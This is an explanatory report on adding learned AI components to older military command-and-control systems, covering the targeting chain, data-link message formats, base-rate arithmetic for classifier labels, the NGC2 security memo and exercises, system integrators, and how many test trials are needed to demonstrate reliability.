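# Adding AI decision-making to older military command-and-control systems: testing, approval and operator trust

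## What command-and-control systems do and where AI enters

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of a commander's authority over military forces. The term also covers the people, procedures, networks and software used to exercise it. Armed forces are now connecting these systems to learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many of the systems were built before such software was practical. Engineers have to make the old and new parts work together, testers have to find out how the combination behaves, officials have to approve it, and an operator has to decide, often quickly, whether to rely on it.

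A long-standing definition from the US Department of Defense (DoD), reproduced in NIST's *Command and Control*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute, is "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" to accomplish a mission. The entry goes on to list what commanders use for the purpose: personnel, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures. Software does not appear by name. (The Trump administration has rebranded DoD as the Department of War, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes; the older name remains in wide use.)

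Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe command as setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control as changing those conditions while events unfold. For example, a commander who orders a battery to protect a port and forbids it to fire into a civil air corridor is exercising command. Moving a launcher when a second raid appears from the north is control. The definition doesn't specify who or what performs either function, so this report can use it to describe a machine taking over a task without settling whether the machine should.

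### From detection to assessment

In an invented example, a coastal state flies an uncrewed aircraft off a large port. The aircraft carries an infrared camera and a learned classifier, a program trained on labelled images to sort flying objects into five types: attack drone, light aircraft, helicopter, bird and other. The aircraft sends reports to an air-defence command post that entered service in 1994. The command post also receives reports from two ground radars and directs a battery of surface-to-air missiles.

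At 04:10 the camera picks up a warm spot low over the water. This is a detection, a measurement at a single moment, and it could be a gull. Software on the aircraft matches the spot with spots in the next frames that belong to the same object, and estimates the object's position, speed and heading. The result is a track, a numbered record that the software updates with each new measurement. Tracking software can split one object into two tracks, or merge two objects flying close together into one, which gives everyone who relies on the tracks the wrong count.

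The next steps are to classify the object and to identify it. Classification establishes what type of thing it is. The classifier labels it "attack drone", with a score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score can be read as a probability only if tests have shown that about 71 per cent of objects scored at 0.71 really are attack drones. Identification establishes whose object it is and whether it is hostile. A picture may not settle that, since both sides may fly the same model of drone. The identification officer at the command post therefore also checks whether the object answers a coded radio query, matches a flight plan and is keeping to the civil corridor. At 04:12 the officer marks the track hostile.

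The officer then nominates the track as a target, and the staff check it against the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may shoot. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the target. The command post sends the battery an order naming the track and a launcher. After the shot, somebody has to assess whether the missile hit and whether the object was what the crew believed it to be. Wrongly marking a target as destroyed takes a live threat off the screen and carries the error into the next decision.

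American forces summarise this sequence in six verbs: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military handbooks, applies the sequence to defence against drones in *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* and gives its colloquial name, the "kill chain". The first four verbs come from a prediction, and "engage" and "assess" came later. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the US Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, told a symposium in 1996 that early in the next century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface.

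The amount of checking the chain allows depends on the time available. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, where staff have time to put the target into a plan, from dynamic targeting, where they find or select it too late for that. The annex warns against equating this distinction with fixed and moving targets, since planners can handle most mobile targets deliberately. The port's defenders have only minutes to respond to the drone offshore, so they have little time to discover any mistake the classifier makes.

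Allies do not all make the same check at the same step. In a reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2022), Italy holds that forces obtain positive identification during mission execution only in dynamic targeting, specifically in the "fix" step. A program that passes tracks between two national headquarters therefore has to be designed with some assumption about whether anyone has already identified the object.

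### Labelling, recommending and acting

AI can enter at any of these steps, in one of three roles. It can label data, as the classifier does when it attaches "attack drone" to a track. It can recommend, by ranking targets or proposing a plan while a person formally decides; software in this role is called a decision-support system. Or it can act under delegated authority, carrying out a step within limits that a commander set beforehand. Researchers on automation often divide the work more finely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whose scheme Richard and colleagues cite, split it into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Labelling covers roughly the first two.

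The table applies the three roles to the port.

| Step | AI labels data | AI recommends | AI acts under delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks a warm spot as a possible object | Suggests where to point the camera | Turns the camera |
| Track | Scores whether a radar track and a camera track are one object | Suggests that an operator merge them | Merges them on every screen |
| Identify | Names the type of object | Proposes "hostile" to the officer | Sets the identity to "hostile" |
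| Nominate | Flags tracks near the civil corridor | Ranks tracks by threat | Adds a track to the target list |
| Approve | Marks which rules of engagement apply | Drafts options for the commander | Approves tracks that meet preset criteria |
| Task | Estimates which launchers are ready | Proposes a launcher and missile | Sends the firing order |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after | Suggests a second shot | Closes the track |

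Not every entry in the right-hand column is dangerous. Turning a camera is a minor action, though the camera stops covering the area it was pointed at. Delegated action also long predates machine learning. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on warships since 1980, follows rules written by engineers to find, track and fire at an incoming missile without a separate order for each shot.

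Maven Smart System, a C2 platform that the American company Palantir builds for the US military, both labels images and recommends actions. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes image-recognition software that draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. A separate "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" proposes which weapons platform and munition to use against each target. Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). The same report traces the software to a 2017 project for labelling drone imagery, so the programme went from labelling images to proposing weapons within nine years. An approval based on the original role would be little evidence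 that the system is fit to propose weapons.

Recommending is harder to separate from acting with an AI agent, a language model that is given tools, memory and a goal and chooses its own sequence of steps. In June 2026 DoD announced Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. This is nominally recommending, but Richard and colleagues object that an agent that chooses which sources to query also determines what information reaches the commander, and so already makes part of the decision. For example, if an agent at the port queries the radars about the northern approach but never the southern one, the commander gets options only for the north. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning about how agents work, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no experiments of their own.

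Officials and critics commonly describe oversight by the position of a human relative to a "loop". A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot carry out an action until a person approves it, and *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the officer in the loop, the battery does not fire at a track until the officer approves that particular track. With the officer on the loop, the battery fires at any hostile track within eight kilometres unless the officer cancels the shot. Both phrases need to be tied to a specific step, because the port's owners could truthfully say that a human is in the loop if an officer approves each shot but nobody checks the classifier's labels. Neither phrase indicates whether the officer has the time or the information to refuse.

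Directing missile strikes is also only part of what C2 systems do. In *Trust in AI*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill expect AI to take a growing part in many C2 activities, well beyond the "killer robots" of public debate. Richard and colleagues give examples such as keeping a shared picture across a group of ships, drafting campaign plans and reallocating units as they tire or take losses. An incorrect label in a logistics plan sends fuel to the wrong place, and the consequences may take days to appear.

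### What makes a system legacy

A legacy system is a C2 system already in service whose interfaces, data formats and approvals predate the AI added to it. The command post at the port does its job, and its crews know it well. Adding AI to it is difficult because of design choices that were sensible when its builders made them, not because of its age alone.

Each track report in the system has a fixed set of fields, and the identity field accepts only one of five values: unknown, friend, neutral, suspect or hostile. It can't hold an AI output such as "attack drone, 0.71", so whoever writes the connecting software must choose the score above which a track is reported as "suspect". That programmer therefore decides when the crew is alarmed, perhaps a year in advance and far from the port.

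The software in an older command-and-control system is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. An engineer can also trace that output back to a written rule. A trained classifier whose settings no longer change will usually give the same answer to the same image too, but nobody wrote the rule it follows, and a slight change of light or angle may produce a different label. An AI agent can vary more because each step feeds the next, so two runs from an identical start may end in different places.

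A system needs a formal security approval, called an authority to operate, before it may run on a military network. The approval covers one configuration of specified equipment, software versions and connections. The command post got its approval with two radars attached. The uncrewed aircraft is a new connection, and each retraining of the classifier produces new software.

Over decades of service, crews have built their habits around the old displays, and other systems have come to depend on the old messages. Many of these older systems also served a single purpose. The U.S. Army's July 2026 announcement, *Army leaders*, lists fires (artillery and missiles), logistics and airspace management as functions that the Army's older systems handled separately. Some older systems do get replaced. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that DoD's AI chief says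 Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Where replacement is slow, old and new systems have to exchange data in the meantime.

### Checking that it works

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it does what its users need under real conditions. Suppose the specification for the port's classifier requires it to identify the aircraft type correctly in 95 per cent of daylight images taken within five kilometres. Testers can verify this by running the classifier on a set of such images and counting the correct answers. But the crew needs to avoid shooting down the rescue helicopter that flies home before dawn, and the specification doesn't cover darkness, so the classifier could pass verification and still fail validation.

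A useful test result therefore states the system's operating envelope, meaning the conditions in which testers have shown that it works. For the classifier, these might include the coast where its makers gathered the images, the weather, the types of aircraft in the training data, the absence of decoys and a working data link. The classifier may still perform well outside the envelope, but nobody has shown that it does, and the crew cannot rely on a drop in its score as a warning.

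Richard and colleagues treat testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system as separate acts. Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge the data against stated criteria. The authority that decides whether to field the system weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and is usually outside the test organisation. A commander short of air defences might reasonably accept the classifier despite its gap at night, provided someone has pointed out the gap.

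These questions are pressing because the software is spreading quickly. Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a DoD official told a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The US Army has begun fielding Next Generation Command and Control to replace its single-function systems, and tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026). DoD also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), but a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress.

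## Connecting learned software to older networks and message formats

The port's classifier gave a warm spot over the sea a score of 0.71 for "attack drone". To reach a missile battery or a frigate further out, that result has to cross a tactical data link, a radio network on which military units exchange short messages in a fixed format. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, a public guidebook, describes such links as distributing information from radar, sonar, coded identification queries, electronic warfare, visual sightings and units' reports about themselves. Operators in the Battle of Britain passed their radar tracks on by voice. Later message formats hold roughly the same information (where an object is, where it is heading and whose it is) and were not designed to carry a classifier's scores.

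### What a Link 16 message holds

NATO members and several other countries use the Link 16 data link to share a near-real-time picture among aircraft, ships and ground forces. American manuals long called it TADIL J, as in the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000).

Units on the network synchronize their clocks and divide each second into 128 slots of about 7.8 milliseconds. Each unit transmits only in the slots that planners assigned it before the mission. A frame of 1,536 slots lasts 12 seconds, so a unit that reports a track once per frame updates it every 12 seconds. A slot holds a few hundred bits, enough for a position and a heading. At 450 bits a slot, a 50-kilobyte infrared image would take about 890 slots, more than half the frame. The aircraft is therefore unlikely to send the image, even though an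 officer could use it to check the classifier's label.

An air track message gives the track's number, position, altitude, course and speed. It also has an identity field with seven possible values: pending, unknown, assumed friend, friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. A separate track quality number, from 0 to 15, indicates how accurately the reporting unit knows the object's position. This number is easy to misread as confidence in the identity. A radar can follow a rescue helicopter with high track quality while nobody at the command post knows what the object is.

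Track quality also helps determine which unit reports a track. The unit with the better position data reports it and the others do not, which keeps duplicates off the network. At the port, a ground radar may well take over reporting from the uncrewed aircraft for this reason, even though only the aircraft's camera has captured the object's shape. Crews have separate procedures for disagreements about identity.

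The port's 1994 command post creates another mismatch because it has only five identity values, and "assumed friend" is not one of them. The programmer who connected it to the frigate's system must have chosen in advance whether it shows an "assumed friend" track as "friend" or "unknown". Showing "friend" gives the object more protection than the frigate's crew intended, and showing "unknown" gives it less.

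### One label in place of five probabilities

The classifier gives each object five scores, one for each type of object, which add up to 1. Suppose the connecting software reports any track that scores 0.70 or more for "attack drone" as "suspect". Two objects score 0.71 for attack drone, but one also scores 0.25 for helicopter and the other 0.25 for bird. The identification officer sees both labelled "suspect" and has no reason to telephone the rescue service about the possible helicopter. A third object, which scores 0.69 for attack drone, appears as "unknown", although the evidence that it is an attack drone is almost as strong.

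The label also discards evidence that a later program could have used. If a drone and a harmless object are equally likely beforehand, and two sensors make independent errors, then two scores of 0.65 combine to 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²), or about 0.78, which is above the threshold. But each score alone is below it, so the command post receives "unknown" twice and has no scores to combine.

How often a label is right depends on how common hostile objects are. Suppose the port's owners let the software set "hostile" by itself. Out of 10,000 tracks, 2 per cent, or 200, are hostile, and the software flags 95 per cent of those, which makes 190. It also flags 3 per cent of the other 9,800, which makes 294. The crew now has 484 "hostile" labels, and 190 of them are correct:

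0.02 × 0.95 / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.39

Software that catches 95 per cent of threats can still be wrong in 61 per cent of the cases it labels "hostile". In a large raid where 20 per cent of tracks are hostile, the same software's "hostile" labels would be right 89 per cent of the time, but the operator would see the same word on the screen. A wrong "hostile" label can kill a friendly crew, as happened when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war of 2003.

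A score has the same weakness, but a receiving station can correct for it. Suppose that in a set of test images where half the objects were drones, testers found that 71 per cent of the objects scored 0.71 were drones. At the port, only 2 per cent of objects are drones. If drones look the same in both places, and so do other objects, the odds of 0.71 to 0.29 are divided by 49, and the chance that this object is a drone falls to about 5 per cent. To make that correction, an analyst needs both the score and the make-up of the test set, and the identity field contains neither.

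### Delay, units and refused commands

A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 3 kilometres between two updates 12 seconds apart. Receiving systems compensate by moving the jet's symbol along its last reported course, which works while the jet flies straight. If the jet turns sharply by 90 degrees just after a report, the symbol will be about 4.2 kilometres from the jet when the next update arrives.

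Time stamps can hide further delay. Suppose the classifier takes two seconds to process its images and the message then waits two seconds in a queue. If the connecting software stamps the report with its time of arrival, the jet is a kilometre from its reported position, and the message contains no sign of the error. Tracking software that compares this report with a radar report that arrived without delay may treat the jet as two aircraft.

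Units cause similar trouble. If a system reads a speed of 250 metres per second as 250 knots, it records the object as moving at only 129 metres per second. Altitude may mean height above sea level in one system and height above a mathematical model of the Earth in another, and these can differ by tens of metres. Engineers can find such faults with ordinary tests, provided they think to send data for a known object through the whole chain and compare the output with the input.

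Commands travel in the opposite direction and have their own standards, such as STANAG 4586, the NATO agreement on controlling uncrewed aircraft from a common ground station. It defines messages for steering the aircraft, pointing its sensors and receiving its status. A module supplied with each type of aircraft translates between these messages and the aircraft's own commands. The standard also defines five levels of control: receiving the aircraft's data second-hand, receiving sensor data directly, controlling the sensors, controlling the flight, and full control including launch and recovery. A station may therefore be allowed to point the camera but not to change the route.

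An aircraft may reject a command because the sender lacks the authority to give it, because the message has expired, or because the order would take the aircraft outside a programmed limit. The rejection must reach the person who gave the order. Suppose the command post orders an aircraft to point its camera south, the aircraft rejects the order because it is low on fuel and flying home, and the connecting software drops the reply. The order still shows as sent, so the staff wrongly believe the aircraft is watching the southern approach.

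The US Navy had a larger-scale problem with refused inputs in May 2025, while trying to launch 30 drone boats. *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post, reprints part of a Wall Street Journal account by Shelby Holliday and colleagues from that November. The boats, which relied on autonomy software called Lattice from the American defence company Anduril, rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors cited safety and security violations and "misguidances" by the contractor. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software's configuration.

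The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats were idled and quotes Anduril's blog post responding to the press coverage: "We do fail … a lot". An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, but she was answering questions about other incidents.

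A malformed message, an expired message or a missing permission could each cause rejected inputs. The sailors' complaint about configuration suggests that the problem was how someone had set up the software rather than a learned model. The episode is still relevant to learned software, because engineers often program a vehicle to stop when it can't accept an instruction, which is safe on an empty range but dangerous in a crowded exercise. Reuters reported that in a separate Navy test off California in July 2025, with boats from the companies Saronic and BlackSea, one boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck.

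### Provenance and feedback

A track message identifies the unit that reported the track, but it has no field for the version of the classifier that produced the label, the threshold the programmer chose or the sensor that supplied the image. If a port's owners retrain their classifier and it starts to label fishing boats' flares as drones, a frigate's crew receiving the tracks can't tell which labels came from the retrained version.

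Without provenance, a system can also count one observation twice. Suppose the uncrewed aircraft reports the object as "suspect" and the command post broadcasts the track. A threat-ranking program on the frigate receives both the broadcast and the aircraft's own data feed, and treats them as two sources that agree. Two independent scores of 0.71 would justify a combined score of about 0.86, by the same arithmetic as before. But both reports come from the same camera, so the score should remain 0.71. If the aircraft then uses the frigate's higher threat ranking as an input to its own classifier, the score can rise again without any new evidence.

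Older networks had this problem before machine learning, and the rule that only one unit reports each track is partly a defence against it. The rule works for tracks sent as track messages, but it doesn't cover a program that reads the shared picture and publishes a new assessment under its own name. It gives even less protection where AI agents pass findings to each other in ordinary sentences. The loop can also form more slowly, through retraining. If engineers retrain the classifier on tracks that officers marked "hostile", and the officers had mostly accepted the classifier's suggestions, its own mistakes become training data.

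### Gateways, open interfaces and a shared data layer

The quickest remedy is a translation gateway, a device or program that converts messages from one format to another so that neither connected system has to change. Osborn (2026) describes one made by Curtiss-Wright, TCG HUNTR 1.3, which converts between Link 16, the related naval format Link 22, the Variable Message Format that ground forces use, and MAVLink, a protocol common on small drones. It handled several of these together in Timber Express, a German-led exercise. According to the manufacturer, adding MAVLink puts drones' positions into the wider tactical picture and lets command systems send the drones mission orders.

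The vendor's evidence for this concerns whether messages get through. A gateway can only pass on information that the destination format can represent. If each pair of systems has its own gateway, ten systems need 45 gateways, and an update to one system can disrupt nine of them. Each gateway also adds a network connection, which affects the authority to operate.

With an open interface standard, the ten systems need ten adapters, because every developer writes to the same published set of messages. The US Air Force's Universal Command and Control Interface is one such standard for assigning tasks to vehicles and sensors and reporting the results. Its messages follow a published schema rather than a tightly packed radio format, so the standard's managers can add a field for a score or a source in a new version. Systems still on the old version will ignore the field or reject the message.

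The Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture sets rules for how an aircraft's mission software, which decides what the aircraft should do next, connects to the software that flies it. The government, rather than a supplier, owns the rules. In 2025 and 2026 the Air Force used the architecture on prototypes of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Collins Aerospace supplied mission software for General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI supplied it for Anduril's YFQ-44A.

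This is good evidence that one company's software can run on another company's aircraft, but it doesn't show whether the software behaves acceptably there. Two programs may both accept an order to guard an area, yet one may chase an intruder over a border while the other stays put. Both would pass a conformance test. Freedom to swap software also increases the number of combinations to test, with three mission programs on four aircraft making twelve.

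The US Army has chosen to replace more of the old structure with Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which puts a shared data layer under all its applications. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes four layers. The transport layer moves data over radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer provides computing and storage. The data layer gives every application a common source, and soldiers use the applications on top. An artillery program and a logistics program then read the same record of a bridge, where previously each kept its own copy.

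Anduril, which leads work on the data layer, argues that the Army can add new systems "without rebuilding the underlying architecture for every sensor, application, or weapon" (quoted in Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*, 2026). The argument is sound on format, and a record in such a layer can keep all five of a classifier's probabilities and its version number. But developers have to fill in those fields and mean the same thing by "confidence". A wrong entry also reaches every application at once, whereas previously it might have stayed in one system. The number of contributors is growing. In October 2026 the Army awarded nine companies first-year contracts worth a total of $93.6 million to build more applications, according to Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

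The older networks will stay in use for years. GAO reports that equipping a single division with all four NGC2 layers costs over $1 billion. Of the $3.3 billion the Army requested for fiscal 2026, $1.7 billion was for the transport layer and only $140 million for the data layer. GAO also criticises the Army for having neither a unit-by-unit schedule up to its tentative 2032 goal nor a life-cycle cost estimate, and DoD accepted both resulting recommendations. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps is the first formation to give up an older network for NGC2 under a new consolidated fielding process. The commander of I Corps, which covers the Indo-Pacific, said in October that the speed of his own rollout "is based on resources available" (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). NGC2 will also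 need gateways until the last unit changes over, and allies will continue to use Link 16.

### The security memo and the exercises that followed

Separate systems keep data apart by default. A clerk with access to the logistics system can't read intelligence reports, because they are on another machine. Once the data sits in one layer, software has to restrict access. Each record needs a marking, each user needs a set of permissions, and the layer has to compare them at every request. AI makes this harder because a summary it writes from a secret report and ten unclassified ones needs a marking too, and a program with wide permissions can leak material to a user who isn't allowed to see it.

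On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer and the authorising official for the NGC2 prototype, signed an internal memo stating that these controls were missing. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing", he wrote, adding that the Army could not verify the software's security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carries Reuters' account, reports that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the platform as "very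 high risk" because of the likelihood of an adversary gaining lasting, undetectable access.

He attributed this to "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without actual oversight, as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril replied that the memo reflected "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and mitigating vulnerabilities. These replies are compatible with the memo, because an eight-week-old prototype may well have such faults, a secure component can be part of an insecure system, and security reviews are meant to find faults early. Anduril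 had also publicised a live-fire exercise in which crews using its software fired in seconds while crews on the older system struggled with delays. The exercise is evidence of the software's speed but not of whether it restricted who could read the data.

The Army had changed its practice by the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation, said every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Army Cyber Command had assessed the system's defences alongside the exercises. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it.

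These measures address the complaints about unvetted applications and unseen activity. They don't show that a user with a low clearance can now open only what that clearance allows. Testers could check this by logging in as such a user and trying to open everything else. The officials quoted are also responsible for the programme's success.

The exercises tested scale and hard conditions more than security. In May 2026, Anduril ran the system in Colorado with over 160 field computers, 2,500 devices and 40 applications under simulated cyber and electronic attack, according to Military Times. In July, about 10,000 people took part in a larger event at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), based on four days at the event and dozens of interviews, found that front-line troops valued the live location tracking and some of the AI-backed applications.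 Soldiers also reported overheating hardware, fairly frequent connection problems and applications that didn't show all the data they needed. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup to tablets they were still learning to use, according to Axios.

The U.S. Army declared NGC2, a programme meant to let systems share data, ready to scale. In the same announcement, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the system, called it "functional but not optimized." After an event in January and February 2026, evaluators from the Army's test command had reported progress in all four layers and successful exchange of data with partners, but noted that nobody had pushed the transport layer to its full capacity. According to GAO, their list for later events covered how the data layer works with the cloud when connections fail, how to streamline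 the translation of data across the system, and where the system is vulnerable.

### The people who join the systems

Someone has to choose the threshold of 0.70, decide how to handle "assumed friend" and make sure the sender finds out when a command is refused. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call the people who do this work integrators, and place them between the developers who build an AI system and the users who rely on it. Besides coordinating technical teams, as a traditional systems engineer does, an integrator has to tell developers how the users work and make sure users know what the output means. Müller and colleagues write that people rarely notice integrators who do the job well, and tend to blame failures on "design faults" or "user error".

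Müller and colleagues' article concerns decisions to go to war, and it argues from concepts and history rather than from measurements. One of its historical cases applies closely to data links. In 1942 American codebreakers worked out that Japan planned to attack Midway, partly because Japanese operators kept using the same codeword for the island. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration and argue that better-trained users would have made a habit of changing codewords.

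NGC2's term for this role is "operational implementation lead". Companies in this role align the system with a commander's priorities and tailor its applications, algorithms and hardware to a mission or region, according to MeriTalk. Each of the two test divisions has its own lead, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. One lead is Lockheed Martin, which had built a rival prototype. DefenseScoop reports that when the Army picked Anduril to lead the data layer, Lockheed was left to implement its competitor's product. As a former rival, Lockheed may be quick to spot faults, but it depends on Anduril for the inside knowledge needed to explain them.

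Some of the work is mundane, such as simplifying logins. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors for a single login with further security checks running in the background. Developers working at desks would probably have missed the problem, and soldiers would have needed developers to fix it.

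Other mistakes are easy to miss. Müller and colleagues observe that a failure of cryptography eventually shows, because the enemy reads the message and acts on it, whereas nobody can rerun a decision to go to war to see whether the advice was bad. Command and control has both kinds of failure. It is obvious when more than a dozen boats won't move. But if the threshold at the port is set slightly too low, a few extra "suspect" tracks appear each shift, and the crew can't tell them from real ones unless the integrator has arranged to log the original scores, the threshold and the software version with each label.

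## What tests can show about learned software

Most of the software in the port's 1994 command post is easy to test. For example, one rule might mark a track "friend" if the object answers the coded radio query and matches a flight plan. These two yes-or-no conditions make four cases, and a tester can run them all. Another rule might raise an alert when an object flies faster than 200 metres per second. The tester tries 199, 200 and 201, and can then assume 250 will give the same result as 201, because the code treats every value above the limit alike. Testers check each requirement on the list and rely on the written rules for the cases they don't run.

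Testers have much less to work with when a component is learned, partly because nobody can write a complete list of requirements for it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. If engineers write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", the requirements contradict each other, because the tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, something missing from the list will eventually turn up in the workspace. They may also drop the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, but then the designer has to guess what the arm should do. Requirements for older systems could leave a great deal unstated because human operators filled such gaps with common sense.

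There are also too many possible inputs to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly units in the billions to trillions. Twenty conditions with three settings each already give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Testers can manage with far fewer tests when they can fill in the gaps between test points, as they did with the speed rule. They often can for an aircraft, because testers know from physics to look for abrupt changes in its behaviour near the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, no comparable theory predicts where a learned model will fail, and its weak spots may be scattered through the ordinary range of conditions. DoD concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

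Some outputs have no agreed right answer. Whether an image shows a drone has a right answer, but two experienced officers may prefer different plans for moving six missile launchers. Testers can still run a metamorphic test, in which they change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, replacing a word in an order with a synonym should leave the plan unchanged, and moving a threat closer to the port shouldn't lower its rank. This detects inconsistent outputs but not errors that the program makes consistently.

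A learned component may fail in conditions missing from its training data. Developers normally hold back 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing. If an image classifier's test images come from the same summer flights as its training images, a high score shows only that it works in summer conditions. If the test images are too unlike the training images, the classifier fails and testers learn little about why. DoD notes that how to measure the similarity between test and training data is still a research topic.

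### The number of trials without a failure

Suppose the port's owners accept that they can't test everything, and ask for statistical evidence that the classifier gets at least 99 per cent of encounters right. They first have to define a failure. Overall accuracy is a poor measure, because if 2 per cent of objects are drones, a classifier that never reports a drone is 98 per cent accurate. In this example, a failure is either a missed attack drone or a harmless object labelled as one, and each trial is one encounter.

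Let R be the reliability the owners want to show. If the true reliability were exactly R, the chance of n successes in a row would be R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. If the true reliability were lower, the chance would be smaller still. The testers therefore pick n so that a system no better than R would get through without a failure at most a fraction 1 − C of the time, where C is the confidence:

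Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) = ln(1 − C), and so

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Demonstrating 99 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence takes ln(0.10) / ln(0.99) = 229.1 trials without a failure, rounded up to 230. For 99.9 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, the number is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, or 2,995 trials. Each further nine in the reliability figure requires about ten times as many trials, so 99.99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes 29,956.

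The 90 per cent confidence figure means that a classifier with a reliability of 99 per cent or less would pass this test at most one time in ten, not that the classifier tested has a 90 per cent chance of being good enough.

The numbers above also apply only if there are no failures. To allow one failure and still show 99 per cent accuracy at 90 per cent confidence, testers need to plan for 388 trials instead of 230. Without that allowance, they will often reject a good system. A classifier that is right 99.5 per cent of the time is better than the owners asked for, but it has only about a 32 per cent chance of getting through 230 trials without a failure.

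### Three assumptions

The formula holds if the trials are independent, the conditions are representative and the software doesn't change. Each assumption is hard to satisfy in the field.

Suppose the 230 trials are encounters filmed on ten flights, 23 per flight. Encounters on one flight share the same haze, camera and sun angle. In the extreme case where all the encounters on a flight succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials show, with 90 per cent confidence, only that reliability is at least 79 per cent. Making more flights on different days would fix this, but it costs much more than taking more pictures.

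Representative test conditions are even harder to achieve. If 10 per cent of real encounters happen in darkness and the testers flew only by day, a classifier that is 99 per cent reliable by day could be only 89 per cent reliable overall, because it might fail every time at night. Weighting the trials to match the port's usual traffic fixes this for peacetime. It doesn't help against an enemy who learns that the classifier struggles with drones flying low in front of the setting sun and sends all of them that way, because the formula applies only to encounters drawn at random.

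Each time engineers retrain the software, the count starts again unless they can justify carrying over some of the old evidence. Developers can plot failures against time as the versions improve, and extend the curve to estimate when the system will be good enough. The Department of Defense recommends such growth curves for autonomous systems but cautions that most of the models behind them ignore changes in the environment. A curve based on summer flights can therefore overestimate reliability in November. Some systems also keep learning in service, and repeated exposure to common situations may overwrite what they learned about rare but important ones.

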